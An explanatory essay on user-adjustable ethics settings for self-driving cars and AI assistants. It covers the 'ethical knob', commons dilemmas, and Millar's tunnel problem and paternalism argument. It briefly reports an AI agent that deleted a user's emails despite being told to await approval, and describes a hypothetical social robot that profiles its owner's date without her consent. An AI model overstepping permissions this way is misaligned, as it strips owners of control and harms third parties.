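# User-adjustable ethics settings for cars and AI assistants, and whether individual choice leads to selfish defaults

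## What an ethics setting is and why it became a question

An ethics setting is a parameter, fixed in advance, that determines how a machine acting for one person weighs that person's interests against those of other people. The idea comes from the literature on self-driving cars, where the usual illustration is an unavoidable crash. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, borrow an example from survey research on public attitudes. A car carrying one passenger comes upon several pedestrians too late to stop. If it stays on course it kills them, and if it swerves it kills the passenger. A human driver would have a fraction of a second and would act more or less on reflex. The car has no more time, but it follows rules that someone wrote months or years earlier, when there was time to think about them. This raises the question of who should choose those rules.

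The owner, whom economists and lawyers call the "principal", is the person on whose behalf the car or assistant acts, even if they don't legally own it, so a passenger in a rented car counts. A third party is anyone the machine affects who did not choose its setting, such as a pedestrian. In *Here's a terrible idea*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2014) imagined a menu of settings in which one customer has the car value his life above all others, another has it value all lives the same and minimise harm, and another has it minimise her own legal liability and costs. In its simplest form the setting is a single number, the altruism weight, which is how much another person's gain or loss counts when the owner's counts as 1. A weight of 0 is selfish, a weight of 1 is impartial, and a negative weight is spiteful.

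### Comfort, permission, instruction

People confuse ethics settings with several other controls, including comfort preferences such as seat temperature or the tone in which an assistant drafts emails. Comfort preferences change what the owner gets and have little effect on anyone else. Some settings do both. A passenger who asks for faster acceleration and shorter gaps may think of this as comfort, but a shorter gap also puts some risk on the people in the car ahead, so the choice is partly an ethics setting.

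A permission governs whether the machine may act without asking. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes an example. The wallet lets Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, shop for a user, but the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks the card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. That procedure doesn't determine how the agent treats the seller, or another shopper who wanted the last one in stock. An owner could combine a strict permission with a selfish ethics setting, so that the agent writes a ruthless refund claim but asks before sending it.

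Permissions also raise the question of who decides. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) place agents on a spectrum from those that pause for approval before each action to those that run whole workflows unsupervised, and they observe that it matters whether the developer, the deploying company or the user picks the point. They also report that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta said her agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The permission control failed, and the agent's owner lost her own emails. But permissions and ethics settings interact, because each approval step lets a person consider other people's interests herself. With fewer approval steps, more of those decisions are left to the ethics setting.

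When a passenger hits the brake, or a user tells an AI assistant that a colleague may have the earlier slot, the instruction settles one case that the owner can see. An ethics setting has to cover cases that the owner has not seen and may never hear about. Contissa and colleagues think this difference matters in law. A human driver who stays on course and lets several pedestrians die, when he could have steered into one passer-by, can appeal to the distinction between killing and letting die. They argue that someone who fixes the car's behaviour beforehand cannot, because choosing that it go straight is as deliberate as choosing that it swerve.

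### Who could decide

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, complained in June 2014 that the debate about crashes had skipped this question. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he concedes that it seems odd at first, since programming the car would seem to be the designers' job. Robohub, a robotics site, then polled its readers on who should determine the car's response when either its passenger or a child must die. According to its *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% manufacturers or designers. The poll is weak evidence of public opinion, because only about 113 people answered, 93 of them men, and all were visitors to the site who chose to take part. Still, it is striking that so few readers of a robotics site wanted manufacturers or designers to decide.

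The owner, the maker or the state could choose a machine's ethics setting, or the machine could have none. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the usual names for three of these options. Under a personal ethics setting, each owner chooses. Under a mandatory ethics setting, the state prescribes one setting for all. With no ethics setting, the machine has no rule for preferring one person's life or interests to another's.

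Bracanović also builds into the terms the assumptions that personal settings will be mostly selfish and that the mandatory one will be impartial. He has survey evidence for the first assumption, but it is a prediction, and the one in dispute, so it is better left out of the definition. A regime would still be personal if every owner chose an unselfish setting, and a state could require all cars to prioritize their passengers.

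If nobody raises the matter, the maker chooses the ethics setting. Contissa and colleagues doubt that makers would have much freedom in this, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent, and competition would push makers towards cars that put the passenger first. They also note that buying a car with the preferred setting built in is close to choosing the setting oneself. How much of the choice belongs to the owner rather than the maker therefore depends on how many versions are on sale.

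If nobody gives a car a rule for choosing between lives, it still does something when a crash is coming. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review article on a book about regulating self-driving cars, argues that cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action. A car that simply brakes follows a rule that doesn't mention people, so who gets hurt depends largely on where people happen to be standing. Somebody still has to decide to leave out any preference between people, and some will find the result fair while others will find it an evasion.

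### Four families and a lake

Much of the case against letting owners decide rests on elementary game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

Four families fish the same lake, each with one boat that catches 100 kg of fish a week. Any family could add a second boat and land 30 kg more, but each extra boat thins the stock and cuts every family's weekly catch by 10 kg, including that of the family that added it. That family therefore gains 20 kg, while its three neighbours lose 30 kg between them. The neighbours' loss is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, which a self-interested decision-maker has no reason to count.

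| Neighbours who launch a second boat | Own catch with one boat | Own catch with two boats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 kg | 120 kg |
| 1 | 90 kg | 110 kg |
| 2 | 80 kg | 100 kg |
| 3 | 70 kg | 90 kg |

In every row, a family gets 20 kg more if it launches a second boat. A family that cares only about its own catch will launch one no matter what it expects the others to do. All four families reason this way, so they all launch, and each ends the week with 90 kg instead of 100.

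An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Eight boats on the lake is an equilibrium because a family that pulled in its second boat while the others kept theirs would fall from 90 kg to 70 kg. Four boats is not an equilibrium, even though every family prefers it to eight, because any one family could go from 100 kg to 120 kg by adding a second boat.

In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, each party does better by the selfish choice whatever the others do, yet all do worse when everyone makes it. For the textbook version with two players, Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, write the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when neither does, and S the payoff for cooperating alone. If the three neighbours act together, the fishing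 payoffs are 120, 100, 90 and 70. The tragedy of the commons is the same structure among many users of a shared resource, who together overuse it. Understanding the table would not help the families, because none of them has made a mistake. A promise to keep to one boat would not help purely selfish families either, unless something enforced it.

An externality alone does not create a dilemma. If each extra boat had reduced every family's catch by 5 kg instead of 10, four extra boats would have left every family with 110 kg, and the harm each did to the others would have been worth accepting. So anyone who claims that individual choice leaves everybody worse off has to show that the selfish option benefits the chooser and that its total harm to others is greater than that benefit.

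Suppose each family now hands its boats over to an automatic agent with an ethics setting. An agent with an altruism weight of one half counts half of the neighbours' loss, or 15 kg, against its owner's gain of 20 kg, so it launches the second boat. It leaves that boat ashore only if its weight is above two-thirds. If all four agents have such a weight, every family keeps its 100 kg. But choosing the weight poses the same dilemma as launching the second boat, because a family that turns its own agent down to zero gains 20 kg a week whatever the others have set, at least as long as the neighbours cannot see the setting and respond to it.

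This is a small-scale version of the worry about individually chosen ethics settings. It assumes that the person choosing the setting cares only about fish. Many people do not behave like that, and in Ao and Wu's model some of the people prefer mutual cooperation, so they cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do the same. The arithmetic cannot show how many owners are like this or what they expect of everybody else.

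### From cars to assistants

The question took shape within about three years. In August 2014 Lin described the adjustable car in the technology magazine *Wired* and argued against it, mainly because it would shift responsibility to the customer without making progress on the problem. Millar replied in *Wired* the next month that owners should have a say. Gogoll and Müller, whose paper went online in 2016, introduced the contrast between personal and mandatory settings and argued that personal settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma. In 2017 Contissa and colleagues proposed, as an approach to explore, an "ethical knob" that passengers would turn between altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* also proposes the knob, but states more bluntly that only the passenger should decide. Bracanović argued for having no setting at all at a conference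 in Zagreb in 2019.

The question was still about cars until software assistants brought it into ordinary life. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists assistants that disproportionately favour the user or the developer at society's expense among the risks. The developer of an assistant therefore has its own stake in how the assistant weighs these interests, beyond wanting to please customers.

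Assistants that act on their owners' behalf are now mass products. In December 2026 OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced such assistants, called dots, for subscribers worldwide and gave examples of their work. A dot notices that a television has become cheaper since its owner bought it and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. It watches for apartments within the owner's budget, or helps rearrange shifts at a volunteer event. Each of these errands involves third parties, namely the shop, other people looking for an apartment, and the volunteers whose shifts change. The stakes of any one errand are tiny compared with a death on the road, but most drivers will never face the car's dilemma, while an assistant may face a small conflict of interest several times a day.

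Another difference is that a pedestrian has no software to respond to the car, while the landlord or the rival tenant may well have an assistant too, so one owner's setting can interact with another's. Ao and Wu study this interaction in a minimal model. Each person picks either an agent that can only cooperate or one that can cooperate or defect, and the two agents then play a prisoner's dilemma.

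## How the ethical knob would decide

The first version of the dial that Contissa and colleagues propose has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers if that saves someone outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts lives inside and outside the car equally and takes the option with fewer deaths. If the options would kill equal numbers, it needs a tie rule, which could favour the passengers, favour the outsiders or pick at random.

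They test the modes on three crashes that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan drew for their surveys of public attitudes. In each one the car has two options, and somebody dies either way. Even very unlikely events like these will happen once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, according to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, a teaching version of the survey paper.

| Mode | Kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by | Kill one pedestrian, or swerve and kill the passenger | Kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill the passenger |
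|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Passer-by dies | Passenger dies | Passenger dies |
| Impartial | Passer-by dies | Tie rule decides | Passenger dies |
| Egoistic | Passer-by dies | Pedestrian dies | Pedestrians die |

When only people outside the car are in danger, the knob has no effect. At every setting, the car swerves into a single passer-by to save several other people, because Contissa and colleagues hold that the difference between killing and letting die cannot justify a choice made in advance. The passenger cannot change this moral judgement, so no setting suits someone who believes that a car should never steer into a bystander who was safe. Contissa and colleagues describe the settings as corresponding to different moral approaches, but the knob adjusts only how much the passengers count against everybody else. A utilitarian rule, which looks only at total harm, settles the rest.

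The altruistic and impartial modes look almost identical in the table because none of the three crashes has more people inside the car than outside it. If the car held four passengers and there were one pedestrian on the road, the impartial mode would save the four, while the altruistic mode would kill all four to spare the pedestrian, so it can also waste lives. The egoistic mode could extend to what Contissa and colleagues call kin altruism, which protects the passenger's family as well. A passenger could also change the setting for a single trip with a child on board.

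### Weights and probabilities

Cars seldom face a choice between two certain deaths. The road-safety researcher Noah Goodall had criticised crash dilemmas for this reason, and Contissa and colleagues agree. Their second version of the knob therefore slides continuously between the two ends. Its position, x, is the weight given to the passenger's life, and the third party's life gets 1 − x. At x = 0.6, the third party's life gets 0.4, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much.

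The car multiplies each weight by a probability of death. Take one passenger and one pedestrian, and suppose that swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the pedestrian. Call the passenger's risk from swerving p and the pedestrian's risk from going straight q. The expected "disutility", or weighted harm, is then x × p for swerving and (1 − x) × q for going straight. The car takes whichever is smaller, so it swerves when

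x × p < (1 − x) × q

and dividing both sides by x gives

p < ((1 − x)/x) × q.

The car endangers its passenger only if the passenger's risk is below a fixed fraction of the pedestrian's risk. That fraction, the altruism weight, is (1 − x)/x. It equals 1 at the impartial midpoint of the dial, two-thirds at x = 0.6, and 0 at the egoistic end.

In Contissa and colleagues' example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. At x = 0.6, the weighted harms are 0.3 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7 instead, the weighted harm of going straight would fall to 0.28, and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because 0.5 is less than 0.7. The passenger's mild preference for himself would therefore raise the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to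 0.7.

The results become harder to defend when the knob favors the passenger more strongly. In one case from Contissa and colleagues, swerving carries a 10% risk of killing the passenger, and going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian. A car set at 0.6 swerves, because the weighted risk to the passenger is 0.06 and the weighted risk to the pedestrian is 0.4. A car set at 0.95 goes straight, because the weighted risks are now 0.095 and 0.05. Their most extreme passenger values his life at 99 times that of a third party, so his car kills a pedestrian to spare him a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse such choices, and they suggest that these passengers should at least pay more for insurance.

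The table below applies the rule to a pedestrian who will certainly die if the car goes straight.

| Knob position x | Passenger's life counts as | Highest risk to the passenger at which the car still swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 pedestrian | 100% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 1.00 | no limit | none |

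The tolerated risk here is the pedestrian's weight divided by the passenger's, and the pedestrian's weight falls to zero at the egoistic end. Moving the dial from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the tolerated risk from 100% to 96%, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves it, and moving it from 0.99 to 1 reduces it to zero. A passenger would probably see 0.95 and 0.99 as two versions of "mostly me", yet the tolerated risk, and so the pedestrian's protection, is five times greater at 0.95. Marking the dial with the tolerated risk rather than x would make his choice much clearer.

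This also makes the egoistic mode on the three-mode dial look stranger than it did when every death was certain. That mode corresponds to x = 1, where a one-in-a-million risk to the passenger outweighs the certain death of anyone else. A passenger may want his car to favor him without wanting it to go that far, but the dial has no setting between egoism and strict impartiality.

On the altruistic side of the dial, the passenger accepts more risk than he removes from others. At x = 0.25 the altruism weight is 3, so the car will expose its passenger to a 50% risk of death to spare a pedestrian a 20% risk. This raises expected deaths, though some people may admire it as a personal sacrifice. Selfish settings raise expected deaths too, and only the midpoint always minimises them.

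In ordinary crashes, both options may endanger both people, so the rule needs a small change to compare added risks. If going straight carries a 1% risk for the passenger and swerving a 6% risk, the passenger's p is the difference, 5%. Likewise, the pedestrian's q is the amount by which swerving would reduce the pedestrian's risk.

A more serious difficulty is that the passenger sets x at leisure, but the car has to estimate the risks p and q in the last moments before the crash. If its software overestimates the danger to the passenger by a factor of two, the effect is the same as halving the altruism weight, which at a setting of 0.95 is equivalent to turning the knob to about 0.974. Whoever writes the estimating software can therefore make the car more or less selfish without touching the knob, and the passenger would have no easy way to notice.

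### Several people on each side

When more people are involved, the car multiplies each side's weighted harm by the number of people exposed. Contissa and colleagues return to the car at x = 0.6 with risks of 0.5 and 0.9, now with four passengers inside and two people in the road. Swerving scores 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 and going straight scores 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car that swerved when there was one person on each side now goes straight. Dividing each score by the sum of the two gives 0.625 and 0.375, which lets them plot every crash on the same graph without changing the decision.

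This reversal has little to do with selfishness. An impartial car would also go straight, because that leads to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 expected deaths, compared with 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for the alternative.

For n passengers and m outsiders the rule becomes

p < ((1 − x)/x) × (m/n) × q.

A moderately selfish setting gives the passenger less protection than he might expect. If all the deaths are certain, a car at x = 0.6 with one passenger will sacrifice him to save two pedestrians, because his weight of 0.6 is less than their combined weight of 0.8. At 0.75, it protects him against two pedestrians, reaches a tie at three and sacrifices him for four. At 0.99, it would kill as many as 98 people to save him. The three-mode dial leaves out this range because its egoistic mode never sacrifices the passenger.

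### Fewest deaths or the worst-off person

A car can also be impartial without adding up harms. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed in 2017 that the car should choose the option whose worst-off person fares best. If the worst-off people under two options face the same risk, the car compares the second worst-off, and so on. Leben took the idea from John Rawls, who held that inequalities in a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members.

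Contissa and colleagues compare a utilitarian rule with Leben's in a crash that puts no passenger at risk. Going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.8, so a utilitarian car goes straight. A car following Leben's rule compares the highest individual risk in each option, 0.9 and 0.6, and swerves.

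They find this result counterintuitive and argue against it with Rawls's own device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing whose position they will occupy. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 1.8/4 = 0.45 chance of dying if the car swerves (the paper prints 0.5) and a 0.9/4 = 0.225 chance if it goes straight. It would be odd to choose the rule that doubles your chance of dying. They add that a person who dies after running a 0.6 risk is no better off than one who dies after running a 0.9 risk, so the size of the risk is the wrong measure of how badly off a choice leaves someone.

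The calculation depends heavily on the averaging step, which gives each person an equal chance of being any of the four. Rawls refused to let the people behind his veil reason from equal chances, so a follower of his could reject the calculation. The worst-off rule's result would still be hard to accept, because the rule ignores how many people are at risk unless the worst risks are equal. If a pedestrian faced a 0.61 risk of death and a hundred passers-by faced 0.6 each, it would send the car into the hundred, for 60 expected deaths instead of 0.61.

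The utilitarian rule and Leben's rule agree when every death is certain. If the car must kill either three pedestrians or one, the worst-off person dies in both cases, so Leben's rule compares the second worst-off, who survives only if the car kills one. The rules differ when risks are unequal and, as Contissa and colleagues concede, when injuries are unequal. Suppose that going straight will certainly leave one pedestrian paraplegic, which they score at 0.6 of a death, while swerving will certainly make three passers-by lose a leg each, which they score at 0.3 per person. The totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so the utilitarian car goes straight. Leben's car swerves to avoid the worst single injury. Contissa and colleagues think this could be defended on grounds of equality, but they call the conclusion very debatable.

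The decision also depends on the scores. If a lost leg had been scored at 0.15 of a death, the utilitarian car would have swerved too, since three times 0.15 is less than 0.6. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of ways to build ethical behaviour into devices, notes the general problem that there is no obvious reason to score a harm at one number rather than another. The knob's formula avoids this problem only because it counts no harms other than deaths.

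### A knob that sets itself

Some of the knob's inventors later simulated what would happen if cars changed the setting with experience, instead of keeping the passenger's choice of x. Lecture slides by Contissa and colleagues, which followed the paper, give preliminary results for 1,000 cars whose knobs start at random positions. The simulation runs for 1,000 rounds of 1,000 accidents, each between one passenger and one pedestrian. The cars adjust their knobs according to how well they have done, and their choices carry a penalty, which could stand for a fine, a higher insurance premium or a bad conscience. The population quickly became egoistic when the penalty was low and became altruistic when it was high.

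Unsurprisingly, a large enough penalty makes simulated cars less selfish. The low-cost result is more informative, because the cars started with settings spread across the dial and nothing in the set-up kept them there. But "low" and "high" are settings in a program, so a regulator can't use them to work out how large a real fine or premium would have to be.

*A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes a more elaborate version, in which the car uses collisions to learn where to set its knob, seeking a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and society's values. Andrea Loreggia, one of the four researchers, explained the method in a university lecture. Two sets of student notes, La Forgia's and CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, record the details second-hand but agree on the main points.

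Each simulated car has its own neural network, which takes in a description of the crash, including the number of pedestrians, how badly they and the passengers might be hurt, and the moral attitude the passenger has selected. The network then sets the knob, which determines whether the car turns. At first the networks behave at random. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring cars, breeds the next generation from them, and repeats this until the scores are close to the best they will reach.

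The scoring rule, or fitness function, determines what the cars learn. It combines the passenger's own moral attitude with outside incentives (legal sanctions and social norms) that depend on what other cars do. A car is rewarded for turning when the average car would go straight, because it reduces the risk of deaths more than the community does, and punished for going straight when the average car would turn. Turning can therefore score higher in a population of selfish cars than in one where most cars would turn anyway.

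Iacca and colleagues judged the networks partly by accuracy, or how often the car took the preferable action. They also compared the number of victims with those of three reference cars: one that always minimises deaths, one that always takes the optimal action and one that always maximises deaths. The conclusion in La Forgia's notes is that suitable sanctions and rewards can bring the cars to converge on socially valuable behaviour. Accuracy is weak support for this because the fitness function defines which action is preferable, so a high score shows only that the networks learned what the researchers rewarded. The victim count is better evidence, since deaths are bad whatever the scoring rule. Either way, the cars' good behaviour depends on someone getting the incentives right, much as it did in the simpler simulation.

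It is less clear that the choice still belongs to the owner. In the 2017 design, the knob's position is the passenger's attitude, and if one option endangers only the passenger and the other only outsiders, some turn of the knob will change what the car does. In the 2020 design, according to CartaBinaria, the position represents the car's own assessment of how much the lives inside and outside matter. The passenger's attitude is one input among several, and the network may have learned to give it a lot of weight or almost none, so moving the passenger's setting from one extreme to the other might make no difference.

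The learned knob also combines values and facts that the formula kept separate. In the formula, x expresses a value and p and q describe facts, so a passenger can work out in advance what the car will do in a given crash, and a court can work out afterwards why it did it. Neither can do so when a single network takes in both the risks and the passenger's attitude and returns one number. However, the 2017 knob requires passengers to choose a number that few people have ever thought about, and a car that adjusts the number to the situation may come closer to what they would have wanted than a setting they picked once in advance.

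Contissa and colleagues ask in their slides whether the car is an alter ego of its user, entitled to whatever biases the user is allowed, or an impartial mediator between people. With the 2017 knob, the car is an alter ego within legal limits. The learned knob makes it more of a mediator, to a degree that depends on the sanctions in the fitness function, which the passenger does not set. The learned knob is therefore somewhere between a personal ethics setting and a mandatory one.

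More recent systems go further in that direction. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a driving program on real traffic data with a penalty for ethical risk, which combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, much as the knob's formula combines probability with weight. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, to crash decisions under two moral theories. The utilitarian version minimises casualties, while the Kantian version forbids using a person merely as a means, whatever the outcome, a kind of rule the 2017 knob had no position for. But the system learns from the judgements of people in general, not those of the particular person in the car.

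## The case for letting owners choose, and how far the charge of paternalism reaches

The philosopher Jason Millar complained in 2014 that the debate had skipped the question of who decides. He thinks that in some crashes the person in the car should decide. He based his argument on a thought experiment called the tunnel problem, which he put to the readers of Robohub.

You are in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across and trips in the middle of the lane. The car cannot brake in time. It can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

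Millar does not think this problem has a correct answer. He argues that for the passenger it is in effect an end-of-life decision, which people will make differently. A very old passenger might always choose to die rather than let her car kill a child, a committed animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would choose not to swerve. He regards all of these choices as reasonable and objects to an engineer picking one, necessarily arbitrarily, and building it into every car.

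### From the hospital to the road

Millar's argument has four steps, most of which draw on medicine. The first is that a device can be a moral proxy. In a hospital, a moral proxy is usually a relative who decides for a patient too ill to speak. A good proxy sets her own preferences aside and reports what the patient would have wanted. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) extends this role to machines, against the common view that artefacts are morally neutral and that only their designers and users are open to moral analysis. His main example is the implanted cardiac defibrillator, a small device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. While it is on, it attempts resuscitation, whatever its wearer would now prefer. Leaving it on is therefore a moral decision, which the device carries out.

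Next, Millar claims that some of these questions are deeply personal and have no objective answer. Third, he argues that medicine leaves such questions to the patient. A person with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying person decides whether the staff should attempt CPR.

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, uses the invented case of a patient named Jane to show what happens when someone else decides. Jane's defibrillator has saved her life twice in almost ten years. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer and wants it turned off so that it will not shock her at the moment of death. Patients compare the shock to a horse's kick in the chest. Her medical team has agreed not to attempt CPR, but the physician in charge of the device refuses to turn it off, saying this would amount to assisted suicide. Millar sides with Jane and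 thinks the engineers who design such a device owe her an off switch.

Millar argues that a car programmed always to protect its passenger acts as its maker's proxy, so a passenger who would have given her life for a child loses a decision that was hers. He calls this paternalism, even when the built-in answer happens to match the passenger's own, because nobody asked her. He concludes that owners should choose, after someone has explained to them what the options mean.

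He thinks car designers should consult owners in proportion to what is at stake, rather than have the car ask about everything. A patient who has consented to a course of treatment in intensive care does not have to approve each drug, and a nurse who picks one without asking does not wrong the patient. Asking owners about every possible crash, he wrote on Robohub, would unreasonably hinder a technology that should reduce crashes overall.

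### Where the medical analogy breaks

The medical step is the strongest of the four. In Relias Media's *Experts*, an article on hospital policy for these devices, the physician Daniel Sulmasy says that clinicians may withdraw an implanted defibrillator for the same reasons as any other life-sustaining treatment, and that its location inside the body makes no moral difference. Patients largely agree. In a survey described by DAIC (2014), a cardiology news site, 78% believed it was unethical for doctors to deactivate a defibrillator against the patient's wishes, and 78% did not consider deactivation at the patient's request to be assisted suicide.

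However, in the same survey, only 15% of the patients had thought about deactivating the device if they became terminally ill, and 3% had discussed its management with their clinicians. Car owners will probably think about their crash settings even less than these patients thought about a device in their own chests, so a right to choose may often leave the decision to whoever picked the default.

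The larger difficulty is that Jane's decision concerns her own death, while the passenger's decision in the tunnel determines which of two people dies. A commenter on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog suggested a medical comparison that seems better. Two patients need the same life-saving organ, and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would understandably choose themselves, but no hospital would run its transplant list this way.

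Medicine sometimes lets one person decide about another's life, but on strict terms. Millar himself describes a Canadian case in which parents refused a routine operation for their severely disabled seven-year-old son, believing that it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the refusal was not in the boy's best interests. A medical proxy has to decide for the patient's sake, whereas a passenger choosing for a child in the road has no such duty and has an obvious reason to favour their own survival.

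### Is there a right answer in the tunnel?

Millar's claim that the tunnel problem has no correct answer is also hard to reconcile with the limits he sets on it, since he thinks it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males. The Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, the Oxford blog post that drew the organ comparison, suggests that if moral commitments count only within a certain range, the problem may have a right answer somewhere in that range that nobody has yet identified. A commenter names the philosopher Roger Crisp as the post's author. Crisp thinks Millar's practical conclusion might still hold, because we don't know which view in the range is correct and so should leave the choice to individuals.

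Uncertainty about the right answer is a weak reason to let owners choose. When a court cannot tell which of two claimants owns a field, it doesn't ask one of them to decide. Uncertainty might justify a compromise, a coin toss or a vote, but it gives no special authority to the person who stands to gain from one of the answers.

Crisp's next argument further weakens the case for individual choice. Some people think that a driver who continues into the tunnel kills the child unjustly, while others think she may defend her own life. Hardly anyone thinks she does wrong by swerving and dying. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and Crisp concludes that, other things equal, designers should program cars to kill their users rather than an innocent person in the way. He makes an exception for someone who steps out on purpose to make the car swerve.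 If no car could recognise such people, he suggests, perhaps all cars should drive on.

The first commenter under the post saw the flaw in this. People approve of the driver's swerve because she gives up her life freely, and few would approve of forcing her to. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. Imposing it on someone can be wrong even if no one could fault her for choosing it. So Crisp's argument is decent advice to a passenger but a poor guide for a manufacturer. Another commenter asked readers to imagine a second child as the passenger, and it is hard to see why that child should die for being inside the car.

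Millar's ban on sexist settings creates a second difficulty for him, whether or not a right answer exists. He presumably excludes those settings because they wrong the person the car selects to die. If so, he already accepts that a stranger's claim can override an owner's convictions, and he needs to explain why the child's claim not to die for the passenger's benefit doesn't override them too.

### What counts as paternalism

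Paternalism is overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Millar uses the word more loosely, for answering a deeply personal question for someone without asking her, and some of his own examples fit the strict definition poorly. Jane's physician refuses to switch off her device because of what he thinks doing so would amount to, and he does not argue that the shocks are good for her. In another example, a care robot stops bringing alcohol to Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a bad fall. The robot explains that this is for her safety, but Millar supposes that the manufacturer's real reason would be to limit its liability.

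Jane and Mia may still have a grievance, because someone has interfered in a matter that was theirs to decide. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on a person is paternalistic only if the choice fell within that person's legitimate sphere. Someone who calls a mandatory ethics setting paternalistic therefore assumes that the car's treatment of the child is the passenger's business, which is the point in dispute.

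Both conditions, the motive and the ownership of the choice, can be checked against particular rules.

| Rule for the car | Owner it overrides | Person it protects | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sacrifice the passenger | One who would die to spare a child | The passenger | Yes |
| Never risk the passenger for an animal | One who would risk her life for a deer | The passenger | Yes |
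| Never kill a pedestrian to save the passenger | One who puts herself first | The pedestrian | No |
| Never choose victims by sex or race | One who wants to | The people singled out | No |

The first row needs two qualifications. First, a maker might refuse to sell a self-sacrificing car because it expected few buyers, which would limit the passenger's options for the maker's sake rather than hers. Second, the passenger's claim to give up a life covers only her own. If her son is in the back seat, hitting the wall would kill him too, so by choosing the altruistic setting she would also be choosing for him.

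The third row shows only that the rule is not paternalistic, and it may still be a bad rule. A woman required by law to die for a stranger's child can object that no one should have to do so much for a stranger. But this is a complaint about how much morality or the law may demand, and unlike the complaint about paternalism, it has to be weighed against what the child stands to lose. It also weakens as the risk to the passenger shrinks. The bioethicist John Harris (2019) made this point in a talk criticising the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collects people's judgements about crash dilemmas. He argued that drivers are not free to impose death on innocent road users whenever the alternative carries even the slightest risk to themselves. Near the egoistic end of the ethical knob, where a car kills a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk, the passenger cannot object that she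 would otherwise have had to give up her life.

The same test works for household machines. Millar imagines Steve, who owns a small social robot called Jibo and uses it as a "wingman". While Steve is in the kitchen, Jibo tells his date several sensitive stories about him to improve his chances. Millar treats this as a wrong to Steve, who had no say in it, and that seems fair. But Jibo also starts conversations with the date to gather data about her, and uses social networks to build a profile of her. She did not choose this either. Steve should decide what the robot may reveal about him, but he should not be the only one who decides how far it may investigate his guests.

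Millar proposes that designers consider all "moral users", meaning everyone whose moral situation a technology affects. In Jane's case, he lists her physician, the nurses and paramedics who might deal with the device, and her partner. By that definition, Steve's date is a moral user of Jibo, and the child who trips in front of the tunnel is a moral user of the car.

### What the owner can still claim

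Once third parties get what they are owed, the owner clearly has a right to be more generous than the rules require and to set the knob's altruism weight as high as she likes, at least when she is alone in the car. Nyholm (2018) suggests a similar middle ground in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, a review of the debate. Everyone's car would have to stay within certain general boundaries, within which some people could be more altruistic than others are expected to be, if they sincerely wish it. He adds that giving owners some choice might make it easier to hold them responsible for what their cars do. Whether owners may also turn the knob some way towards selfishness depends on how much the rules can fairly demand of them, and the charge of paternalism doesn't help to settle that.

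Millar's objection to letting engineers decide also holds up, because knowing how to build cars doesn't give them the authority to decide who should die in his tunnel case. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) similarly warn that technology can leave personal decisions to designers and manufacturers who have neither the right nor any particular competence to make them. But this is as much a reason to let lawmakers decide as it is to let owners decide.

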